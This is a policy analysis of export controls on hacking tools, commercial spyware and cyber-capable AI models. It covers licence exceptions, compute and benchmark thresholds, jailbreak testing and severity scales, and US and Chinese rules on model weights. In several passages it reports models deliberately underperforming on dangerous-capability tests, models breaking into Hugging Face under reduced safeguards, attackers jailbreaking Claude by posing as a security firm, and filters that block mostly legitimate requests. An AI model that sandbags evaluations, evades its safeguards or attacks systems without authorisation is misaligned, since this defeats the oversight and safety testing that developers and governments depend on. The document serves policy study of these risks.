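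Suppose a company sells a foreign bank a penetration-testing tool that falls under the entry because it delivers exploits and controls the machines it breaks into. ACE covers the sale if the bank is in France. ACE generally excludes private customers in China, but it makes an exception for a "favorable treatment cybersecurity end user", a category that includes banks, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies. The definition of a government end user leaves out everyone in that category, so even a state-owned Chinese bank qualifies. ACE would not cover a sale to a Chinese software company unless the export was for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The seller could not use ACE if it had reason to know that the bank planned to test somebody else's network without permission.

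If the seller offers the same tool to a Chinese ministry or a contractor acting on its behalf, ACE is unavailable and the seller needs a licence unless another exception applies. BIS relaxes the rule slightly for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, which are in group D but also in a more favoured group, A:6. Their national incident response teams can receive cybersecurity items for responding to incidents, disclosing vulnerabilities or investigating crimes. Their police can receive only "digital artifacts", the traces an intruder leaves on a system, and only for certain investigations. The seller would therefore also need a licence to supply the penetration-testing tool to an Israeli police force, unless another exception applied, though that application might have a better chance of approval.

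### What the rule costs researchers

The 2021 rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the 2015 draft, which suggests that the changes had answered most of the objections. But commenters still told BIS that researchers often share exploits and vulnerability information without a specific fix in mind, and that the definitions of disclosure and incident response were too narrow to cover this. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2022) that many of the activities they described, such as sharing attackers' tactics, were not controlled. It promised guidance but did not change the definitions.

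Another commenter warned that companies would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them, which would discourage collaboration. BIS agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the requirement, because a government could otherwise obtain the tools through an intermediary. A company with lawyers can manage such checks, but an independent researcher may stop answering messages from certain countries. That lost collaboration would not appear in licensing statistics.

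BIS expected the burden to be small. In 2020, American companies made 980 shipments under the existing entries that the rule changed. Of these, 120, worth about $1.9 million, went to countries in D:1 or D:5 and would have needed a licence under it. BIS had no direct data for the new entries but estimated that about 1,010 shipments would qualify for ACE. It put the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but no commenter offered another figure. The law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), judged that ACE depends so much on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow set of them.

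The rule also left a potential loophole. When a hacking tool contains certain encryption functions, the older encryption entries, which have their own licence exception, take precedence over the new ones. A seller could have added encryption to a tool and exported it without meeting ACE's condition on unauthorised use. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes how BIS closed the loophole in May 2022 by adding the same condition to the encryption exception.

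### Whether an AI model is "specially designed" for intrusion

BIS wrote these rules before AI models could produce advanced exploits. Read literally, the entry's phrase about generating intrusion software describes what the best closed models did on about half of the ExploitBench tasks. Whether the entry covers such a model depends on the words "specially designed or modified". Under the EAR's general definition, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. The definition excludes some items, including certain software developed for general purposes.

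A general-purpose model probably falls outside the entry. The training that enables it to write an exploit also enables it to write a payroll program or repair the flaw, so it is hard to identify a property specific to intrusion. But one could reasonably argue that if a developer deliberately trains a model on thousands of exploit-writing exercises, its skill at them is not just a by-product of general training. Whether the entry covers the model would then depend on the developer's records, which outsiders can't normally see.

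Products built for attack are easier to classify. A model retrained to write exploits and packaged with software to deliver them fits the intrusion-software entry well, as does a scaffold built and sold for the same purpose. But the entry does not cover a public framework such as PentAGI, because published software is generally outside the EAR. BIS's is-informed letter of June 2026 did not rely on the entry. That is consistent with the view that the entry does not cover general-purpose models, though BIS may just have wanted to act quickly.

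If a model did fall under the entry, ACE would also apply to it. Private companies in most countries and Chinese banks could receive the model without a licence, but Chinese ministries could not. This would be a far lighter restriction than the June directive, which covered all foreign access. The condition on unauthorised use might restrict an AI provider more than the seller of an ordinary tool, because a provider that monitors its hosted model may have reason to know about an attack sooner. This assumes that using a hosted model counts as an export, which remains doubtful.

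A government could remove the doubt about what software was designed to do by controlling any software *capable of* generating intrusion software. That wording would cover every model that is good at programming and bring back the objections of 2015 on a larger scale. The drafters of China's October 2026 proposal on AI hacking technology face the same choice.

### Licensing the spyware trade

Commercial spyware is a better test of whether licensing works, because it is easier to write rules for it that don't restrict security research. Penetration testers need tools that deliver exploits, but hardly any defender needs to secretly read a stranger's phone. Bromley and Maletta call the listed surveillance tools "single-use", since their makers design them only for police and intelligence agencies. The industry is also small. They identified 43 spyware makers in 18 states in August 2025, with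 58 per cent in India, Israel and Italy.

In 2017, EU governments granted 16 licences to export systems under the intrusion-software entry and refused 13. From 2015 to 2021, they granted 90 such licences. Bromley and Maletta caution that these figures are hard to interpret because some probably concern penetration-testing tools or exploits rather than spyware.

Another figure suggests that the lists miss many products. EU states reported only two licences or applications for digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers, in 2021 and 2022 combined, although at least 15 companies in the EU make them. One explanation is that the products fall below the technical thresholds on the list, so their makers need no licence. Licensing offices that receive few applications from an active industry should check whether their definitions are too narrow.

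The EU tried to fill such gaps in 2021 with a catch-all control. It covers unlisted surveillance items if the exporter learns, from the authorities or its own checks, that a buyer may use them for repression or serious human rights violations. Four years later, Bromley and Maletta had found no report of an authority or a company invoking it. Exporters have little reason to report themselves, and in many states a government that refuses a licence may have to defend the decision in court. Switzerland lowered that burden in 2015 for internet and mobile surveillance equipment by requiring officials to refuse a licence if there is reason to believe the final recipient will use the goods for repression.

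Sellers can also provide a service instead of delivering software, which export controls may not cover. States disagree about whether letting a customer use spyware on the seller's cloud servers, without downloading it, counts as an export, according to WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025). A hacker for hire who breaks into an account and sends the client its contents may not move any controlled item across a border. Germany responded to part of this problem by controlling technical support for surveillance tools that companies had already exported.

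In May 2026, Human Rights Watch reported that European governments were licensing surveillance exports to countries with long records of abuse, and that enforcement of the EU's stricter rules was inconsistent, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026). Outsiders can't check individual decisions because the EU publishes the types of technology and the destinations separately. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that combining them could breach commercial confidentiality, since so few companies export these products. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commission planned to begin a formal evaluation of the regulation in September 2026.

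### Blacklists and purchasing bans

The United States restricted exports to particular companies. In November 2021, BIS put the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List, along with a Russian and a Singaporean company, and in July 2023 it added four companies from the Intellexa and Cytrox groups. Suppliers then needed a licence to provide the listed companies with items subject to the EAR. BIS based each listing on what the company had supplied and how its customers had used it, so it did not have to define spyware.

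Other measures reduced the companies' income. In March 2023, President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the government or significant risks of improper use by foreign governments. The State Department began restricting visas in February 2024 for people who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse. The Treasury sanctioned people and companies linked to Intellexa between March and September 2024. A seller could quickly lose suppliers, the US government as a customer, and access to banks, wherever it had its offices. In May 2025, the Trump administration reportedly declined to take NSO off the Entity List or to reverse the limits on government purchases.

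People who think the controls failed can point to FinFisher, the maker of the FinSpy spyware, which reportedly moved its spyware work to offices in countries outside Wassenaar after the group adopted the intrusion-software entry. They can also point to Greece, whose government reportedly admitted licensing Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. In that case the control worked as written, but the government approved the export. Some human rights experts object to licensing altogether because it gives official approval to a trade they want governments to ban.

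Those who think the controls raised costs also have evidence. Other companies did not move and tried to comply, and one European maker of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in being subject to controls, since its government might give it more support. There are also fewer places to move to than FinFisher's case suggests. Bromley and Maletta count at least 64 states that apply the Wassenaar dual-use list, and these are home to 95 per cent of the surveillance companies they found. In another 2025 count, they found that only 68 per cent of the companies were in the 43 states that had promised, through EU membership or voluntary agreements such as the Pall Mall Process, to use export controls against abuses. Many sellers therefore need a licence from a government that has made no such promise.

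The evidence of financial harm to companies is strongest for the American measures. Bromley and Maletta say these measures are widely credited with a significant effect on the companies they targeted, and cite a 2022 news report that NSO was taking drastic steps to survive. They attribute part of that effect to the combination of measures, so the Entity List's own effect is hard to isolate. A seller's financial trouble also doesn't prove that governments spied on fewer people, because customers may have bought from someone else. On this evidence, licensing has given governments information and some power to refuse exports, while measures against named companies have done more to make the business costly.

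The American approach could work against a company that sells AI hacking services, because the company could lose its suppliers, bank accounts and customers. It would do much less against a criminal who runs an open-weight model with a free scaffold, because no company is selling the criminal those tools.

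## Setting the threshold for a cyber-capable AI model

A government that wants an export control to cover only some general-purpose models has to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. It can measure what went into a model (computing power or parameters), what the model can do (benchmark scores or results on a cyber range), or how well its safeguards hold. Each measure misses some dangerous models, and developers can avoid the control by staying just below the threshold.

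### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Much of it goes into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A standard estimate for pretraining is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (learned numbers) the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 34 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

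That is just over the most common legal threshold, 10^26. California uses it in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of advanced models to disclose how they manage risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, so a compute threshold lets officials pick out the models they want to examine months ahead. It also exempts most small companies, which can't afford such a large training run.

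But a developer can easily stay under the threshold. The developer in the example could stop training at 33 trillion tokens, or 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and have almost the same model. It could also use distillation, which means training the model partly on a stronger model's answers. This passes on some of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. And if the law counts only pretraining, the developer can do more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

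Progress in algorithms has also brought many leading models below the threshold, even though their developers weren't trying to avoid it. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (2026). In early 2025, Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

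In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov says Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered the two models the United States restricted in June. It would probably have missed most of the models in Anthropic's September misuse cases, since those attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

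Nesov also guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. On those figures, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, which is exactly the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models every year. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a lower proposed threshold of 10^25. He put that at about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models and said a threshold that low could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

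OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure of pretraining, called loss, for limits that laboratories would set themselves to slow AI development in general. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm, even if compute stays the same. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In his examples, as given by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A loss threshold for hacking models would have the same weakness, because a developer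 could train a model to write exploits after the model had passed the test.

### Number of parameters

Parameters are easier to check than compute, at least for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can count them. A threshold based on size would catch the largest models, which are often the most capable. But a developer could get below it by training a smaller model on more text. Halving the parameters and doubling the text leaves the training compute unchanged under the 6*ND* estimate, and the smaller model also takes less compute to run. The law would also have to specify which parameters count, since many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

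Small models can also do more with a good scaffold. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, which automatically searched for better scaffolds for an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. AgentFlow found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used web browser, all confirmed by the browser's maker. The search ran on 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. None of that computation was training, so neither a parameter limit nor a training-compute limit would have covered it. Finding a flaw is easier than building a full exploit, but it is the first step towards one.

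### Benchmark scores

A test of hacking skill measures the ability a government is worried about, regardless of how the developer produced it. A threshold based on such a test would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold missed and exempt a huge model that was bad at hacking.

Choosing a threshold score is difficult. Riegler and colleagues report that Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent. A threshold of 70 per cent would have covered GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld as too dangerous and which finished AISI's simulated company network slightly more often than GPT-5.5. A gap of under three points is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous, but a legal threshold set between the two scores would apply to only one of them.

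Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Companies later stopped reporting their scores because the scores had stopped improving. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent. A threshold based on a hacking benchmark at that stage would cover many ordinary models and could no longer single out the best. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench means that the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger model.

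A developer who wants a model to score low can give it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions. Research that Riegler and colleagues cite also shows that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. A government can make this harder by running the tests itself and keeping the questions secret, as with the classified US benchmarks.

### Performance on a cyber range

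Testing a model on a cyber range shows whether it can link its skills into a whole attack. A model may find flaws well but lose track of stolen credentials halfway through a network, and a benchmark of short tasks would not reveal this. Range tests miss models that can't finish an attack alone but can give a skilled human an excellent exploit. Their results are also weak evidence of how a model would perform on a network that a security team is watching.

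Suppose a law covers any model that completes a range at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of *p* will fail all ten with probability (1 − *p*)^10. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average would therefore be missed about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10), even though the law was meant to cover it. Kimi K3, which succeeded only once, could easily have been missed this way.

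Testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds about one time in ten. At AISI's figure of about $85 for a long run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, those attempts would cost roughly $2,500, plus the cost of the cyber range and staff. Governments can afford this, so there is little reason to base a licence on only ten attempts. Counting completed steps would also help, because it would distinguish a model that stopped one step short from one that achieved nothing.

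A developer running the test could still keep a model below the threshold by limiting its computing budget or giving it a weak scaffold. The law should therefore fix the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools. Even then, Riegler and colleagues argue that the result is a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone else may later build a better scaffold or spend more on computing.

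### How much of the score belongs to the model

In the AgentFlow research, changing the scaffold around the same model moved its pass rate from about 20 to 80 per cent on a set of 89 computer tasks. A 50 per cent threshold could therefore cover the model or exempt it, depending on which scaffold the tester used.

Riegler and colleagues studied the same problem with a very small model. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine vulnerabilities in it, and built a pipeline around copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The pipeline also included pattern-matching rules, test inputs the researchers had written by hand, and a standard tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The pipeline found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on a consumer laptop.

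The researchers then removed the handcrafted parts and ran the same model on the same program. The error detector did not confirm that the model triggered any of the nine flaws. The model pointed to two of the faulty lines but correctly named the type of flaw for only one. In the full pipeline, the one discovery credited to the model was a flaw that another component had already found. Reporting the 9 out of 9 as the model's score would therefore credit it with work done by conventional software.

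This is a case study of one small program, and the researchers had improved the pipeline over five versions against those same nine flaws. An early version reported a perfect result because it read the answers from comments in the code. Real software is far larger, and nobody knows in advance where its flaws are. The researchers also did not vary model size, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have succeeded without the handcrafted parts.

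The 0 out of 9 could support restricting leading models, since an unskilled attacker with only a small model fails. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker but argue that states and organised criminals can build scaffolds, and that anyone can use a scaffold once it is published. They conclude that restricting models is necessary but insufficient. This suggests that setting a threshold should involve testing each model twice, once with a plain scaffold and once with the best available, and reporting both scores.

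It is less clear who should do this after a model's release. Under European Commission guidance from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so it can never meet that threshold, even though the people who build it may have added most of the hacking ability.

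### The strength of safeguards

A government could instead restrict a hosted model only if its safeguards are weak. This threshold would reflect what an outsider can get from the model and give the developer a reason to improve the safeguards. The United States took this approach when it lifted the June directive, after CAISI had tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

Safeguards on a public service don't prevent misuse of stolen weights, and users of an open-weight model can remove them. They also don't cover a developer's own experiments. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was running them with reduced safeguards. Even perfect safeguards on the public versions would not have prevented this. California's SB 53 didn't cover the intrusion either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho,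 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but later asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A developer could pass a safeguards test by training its filters on the jailbreaks that testers are known to use. It could also pass by making the model refuse nearly every request about security, but that would make the model useless to defenders. A fair test has to count both the harmful requests the model answers and the legitimate ones it refuses.

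### Telling offensive from defensive requests

Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 show how hard that is. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories into which it sorts security requests:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The filters are supposed to block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic blocks these too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
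- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. The filters allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
- Benign uses include secure programming, installing patches and investigating incidents. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic says legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ in who is asking and with whose permission. A filter that reads only the conversation can't verify either. The Chinese espionage group exploited this limitation in 2025 by posing as a security company.

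Anthropic uses a "safety margin", which means it blocks some requests that are probably harmless to be surer of stopping harmful ones. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Even an accurate filter can block many defenders. Suppose 1 in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98 per cent of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

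### Why jailbreak counts overstate harm

Testers usually measure safeguards by the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed, and they often have another AI model judge which attempts succeeded. In a separate experiment, Riegler and colleagues tested how reliable such a judge is. Copies of the small model made 225 attempts each against OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attempts covered three harmful tasks, only one of which was breaking into a computer system. The other company's model scored each target's replies.

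The automated judges scored 60.9 per cent of the attempts against GPT-4o as successes, and 40 per cent of those against Claude Sonnet 4. One of the researchers then read every reply scored as a success, looking for concrete steps someone could follow to cause harm. This review lowered the success rate to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o and to zero for Claude Sonnet 4. The judges had often wrongly scored Claude's neatly structured refusals as cooperation. A purchasing rule that used the automated scores and rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both models, even though only GPT-4o had given harmful help.

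The zero is less certain than the difference between the models. A single annotator read each reply once and kept no record of individual decisions, so nobody can measure how often a second reader would have agreed. Nobody read the replies that scored below the judge's cut-off, and some of them may have been harmful. Three automated graders, using a published and stricter scoring guide, rated between 1.9 and 11.6 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's replies as harmful, but all three still rated GPT-4o as worse. Newer models had replaced both targets by mid-2026, so the percentages don't measure current safeguards. The error in the judging could easily recur, though, so a government that bases a restriction on automated scores should have people read a sample of the replies.

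### A scale for jailbreaks

Counting successes also gives a trivial jailbreak the same weight as a disastrous one. Software security has long had a common way to rate the severity of vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI needs one too, because developers will never eliminate jailbreaks and must decide which to fix first. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published with the four categories, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

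The score is the sum of four factors. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than the tools they already have. Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. Assessors may raise the final level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

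If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing.

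The comparison with public tools is the most useful part of the scale for export controls, because a restriction can only deny attackers what they can't get elsewhere. An absolute measure of danger wouldn't account for what is already available. But if several companies release equally capable models at about the same time, each can cite the others as the public baseline, and all of their jailbreaks score 0 even though attackers have gained a great deal. A government could prevent this by comparing each model with what was available before any of them came out.

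### A request to read code and fix its flaws

The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that people still disagree about the severity of the code-fixing jailbreak that Anthropic says prompted the June directive. Under the draft scale, the jailbreak's rating depends on what the model finds.

| Question | Flaws that public tools can find | Serious flaws that no other model can find |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, so scoring stops | High, if the results would help an expert |
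| Breadth | Not scored | High if it works on many kinds of flaw, 0 if on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Moderate, since the request is simple but the attacker still needs an exploit |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Very high, since anyone might make the request |
| Overall level | 0 | Potentially high |

The entries in the last column apply Anthropic's descriptions and are not scores it has published. They show that the same prompt could be harmless or among the most serious jailbreaks on record. Under Anthropic's categories, repairing a simple flaw is benign, finding one that other tools could find is low-risk, and finding one that only Fable can find is high-risk. Nobody can tell which category a request belongs in until the model has read the code, so a filter that judges only the request will often misclassify it.

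Settling the matter requires an experiment in which testers give the same code to the best publicly available models, with an equivalent scaffold, similar time and no extra expert help, and see whether those models find the same flaws. Anthropic says other models could. If an independent laboratory confirmed that, the June jailbreak would score 0. No developer should control the laboratory, because Anthropic wrote the scale soon after the directive and has an interest in low scores for its own products.

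### Combining the measures

A government can best use compute to decide which models to test. A developer whose model passed a low threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, would have to notify officials and give them access. That is a much smaller burden than a licence requirement, which partly answers Sacks's objection. Officials would also need the power to test any model that does nearly as well as the leading models on public tests, since an efficient developer can stay under any compute threshold.

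Whether a model needs a licence would then depend on range and exploit tests with a fixed budget and the best available scaffold. The threshold could be relative, covering a model only while it clearly outperforms any model people can already download. Exporters would find this less predictable than a fixed number, like those in China's October proposal for model weights, so the government would have to publish the current baseline regularly. Strong safeguards could justify easier licence terms for a hosted model, but they should count for very little if the model is open-weight.

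Anthropic has suggested basing the threshold on harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a draft federal bill from the company, which Politico obtained, would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This standard makes the purpose of a control clear, but results from cyber ranges can't be converted directly into dollars or deaths. The same break-in might disrupt one company's work for a day but close a hospital. Officials could use the harm standard to choose which abilities to test for, and base the threshold on the test results.

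Misuse reports would give the earliest sign that the threshold is badly set. If most of the models in those reports fall below it, as they probably would have in 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the measure is wrong or the number is too high. A cluster of new models just under the threshold would suggest that developers are designing models to stay below it.

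## Restricting the export of model weights

The weights file is the part of a model that fits most easily into export law. Sending it is a single event with a sender, a recipient and a destination, which are the details required in a licence application. Export law developed around transfers of fixed information between known parties, as a Just Security article on AI outputs explains. Access to a hosted model fits less well, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel that the United States treated such access as an export in June.

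A control list suits model weights better than an end-use control does. The National Security Policy Center (2025) considers it nearly impossible to prove, from code or from changes to weights, that an exporter knew how the recipient would use them. An official can more easily prove that a company sent a certain kind of file to a certain country.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up 1.4 terabytes. It fits on one hard drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 19 minutes. Copies may exist in dozens of countries within hours of publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that the developer can delete the original download page but can't recall the copies.

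If the provider of a hosted model learns of a jailbreak, it can change the filters for every customer at once. A developer that has published the weights can only release a safer version and hope people switch, which attackers have no reason to do.

Officials therefore have to judge an open-weight model before its release, based on both what it does as released and what others could modify it to do. A fair test would include a version retrained to remove its refusals and improve its hacking.

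### The AI Diffusion Rule

In 2024, a US Commerce Department agency weighed the benefits of open weights against their risks, counting only risks specific to open weights rather than to AI in general. It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should keep monitoring them, according to Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

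In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled advanced chips and the weights of the largest closed models. It gave those weights their own entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the entry excluded all open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The rule required licences worldwide but gave low-risk countries and approved companies easier access.

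*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the exclusion for leaving most open-source AI development outside the control. A company would have needed permission to send a closed model to one foreign customer, but not to publish an equally capable model. The exclusion makes more sense if the purpose was to protect a lead. Closed models were ahead in early 2025, so a careless transfer of their weights could have given away capabilities that no downloadable model yet had. This reasoning weakens as open-weight models catch up.

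BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, and formally did so in November 2026 as part of a new regulation on remote use of chips. BIS says in that regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it never enforced the rule, so nobody found out how well the control on model weights would have worked. There is no record of how long licences would have taken, how many BIS would have refused, or whether developers would have trained models to stay under the threshold. Going by Kaplan's figures, the threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

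### China's draft list

China's government had been weighing openness against control for months before it proposed limits of its own. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI but also, in the same speech, for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against focusing only on the call for openness. Chinese law commits the state to emphasize development and security equally, and he thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. That month the commerce ministry was already consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on how to limit transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

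On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission (Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. The catalogue is long-standing, and the ministries revise it regularly. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes the July 2025 revision, which added some battery and metal-extraction technologies and dropped traditional Chinese architectural techniques.

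Two of the entries concern hacking directly. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's explanation. The draft would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and mutate it (rewrite it, for example so that security products no longer recognise it). AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would be restricted, so a company would need a permit to export the technology. The ministry said that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and that it could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained it.

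It is reasonable to treat malware that rewrites itself differently from a tool that finds flaws, because defenders have much less use for the malware. But a good general-purpose model can both write such malware and find flaws. If officials counted every model that can write malware as malicious-code technology, its developer could not export the weights at all. The prohibition would miss the models that attackers have mostly used if it covered only products built for the purpose. According to the longer transcript in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ministry said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical criteria. The wording of those criteria will therefore matter more than the names of the entries.

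The draft has separate entries for general-purpose models. It restricts the export of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). According to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, the draft also prohibits exporting a model of any size that provides services after training on China's "core data", and restricts one trained on "important data". Both terms are legal categories for information that the state considers sensitive. The draft also restricts the export of AI agents above a certain level of performance, and prohibits it if their main use is in defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

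Neither size nor training data measures how well a model can hack. DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, about a third of the size threshold. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, so the size threshold could rise as large models become common. It is less clear how the threshold would adapt to small models that become more dangerous.

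The ministry is mainly concerned with whether restricted technology leaves China, so a developer would not need permission to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets their own software send it requests). This is almost the reverse of the American directive of June 2026, which restricted foreign access even when the weights stayed in the United States. The Chinese draft would not stop a foreign attacker from renting a hosted Chinese model.

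### The registration duty already in force

Chinese companies must already register before they export any technology on the draft list. This requirement began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also applies to exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. It covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts the technology's owner or controller outside China, so a developer can't avoid registration by selling itself to a foreign company. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

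The company reports the technology's sender and recipient, its destination, its intended use and the expected price. The form suits private deals better than public releases, which have no single recipient or destination. Yuyuan Tantian still reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. If that is right, registration delayed them by less than a week. The account has an interest in showing that the rules are light, but it also reports that lawyers who took part in the consultation still wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

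### A 2.8-trillion-parameter model under the draft

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE. That is well over the size threshold, but Moonshot AI published the weights in July, and the draft excludes technology that is already public. Suppose that after the list takes effect as drafted, Moonshot finishes a successor of the same size, trained without core or important data, and officials do not consider it malicious-code technology. Moonshot publishes the weights and then sells a private version to a bank in Indonesia.

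| What Moonshot does | Result under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic permission | The draft favours open-source release |
| Installs the published weights, unchanged, on the bank's servers | Probably no permit | The technology is already public |
| Retrains the model and installs the unpublished version on the bank's servers | Permit needed | Restricted technology leaves China |
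| Runs the unpublished version on its own cloud in Indonesia | Automatic permission | The ministry considers this a lower risk |
| Lets the bank query the unpublished version on servers in China | No permit | The weights do not leave China |

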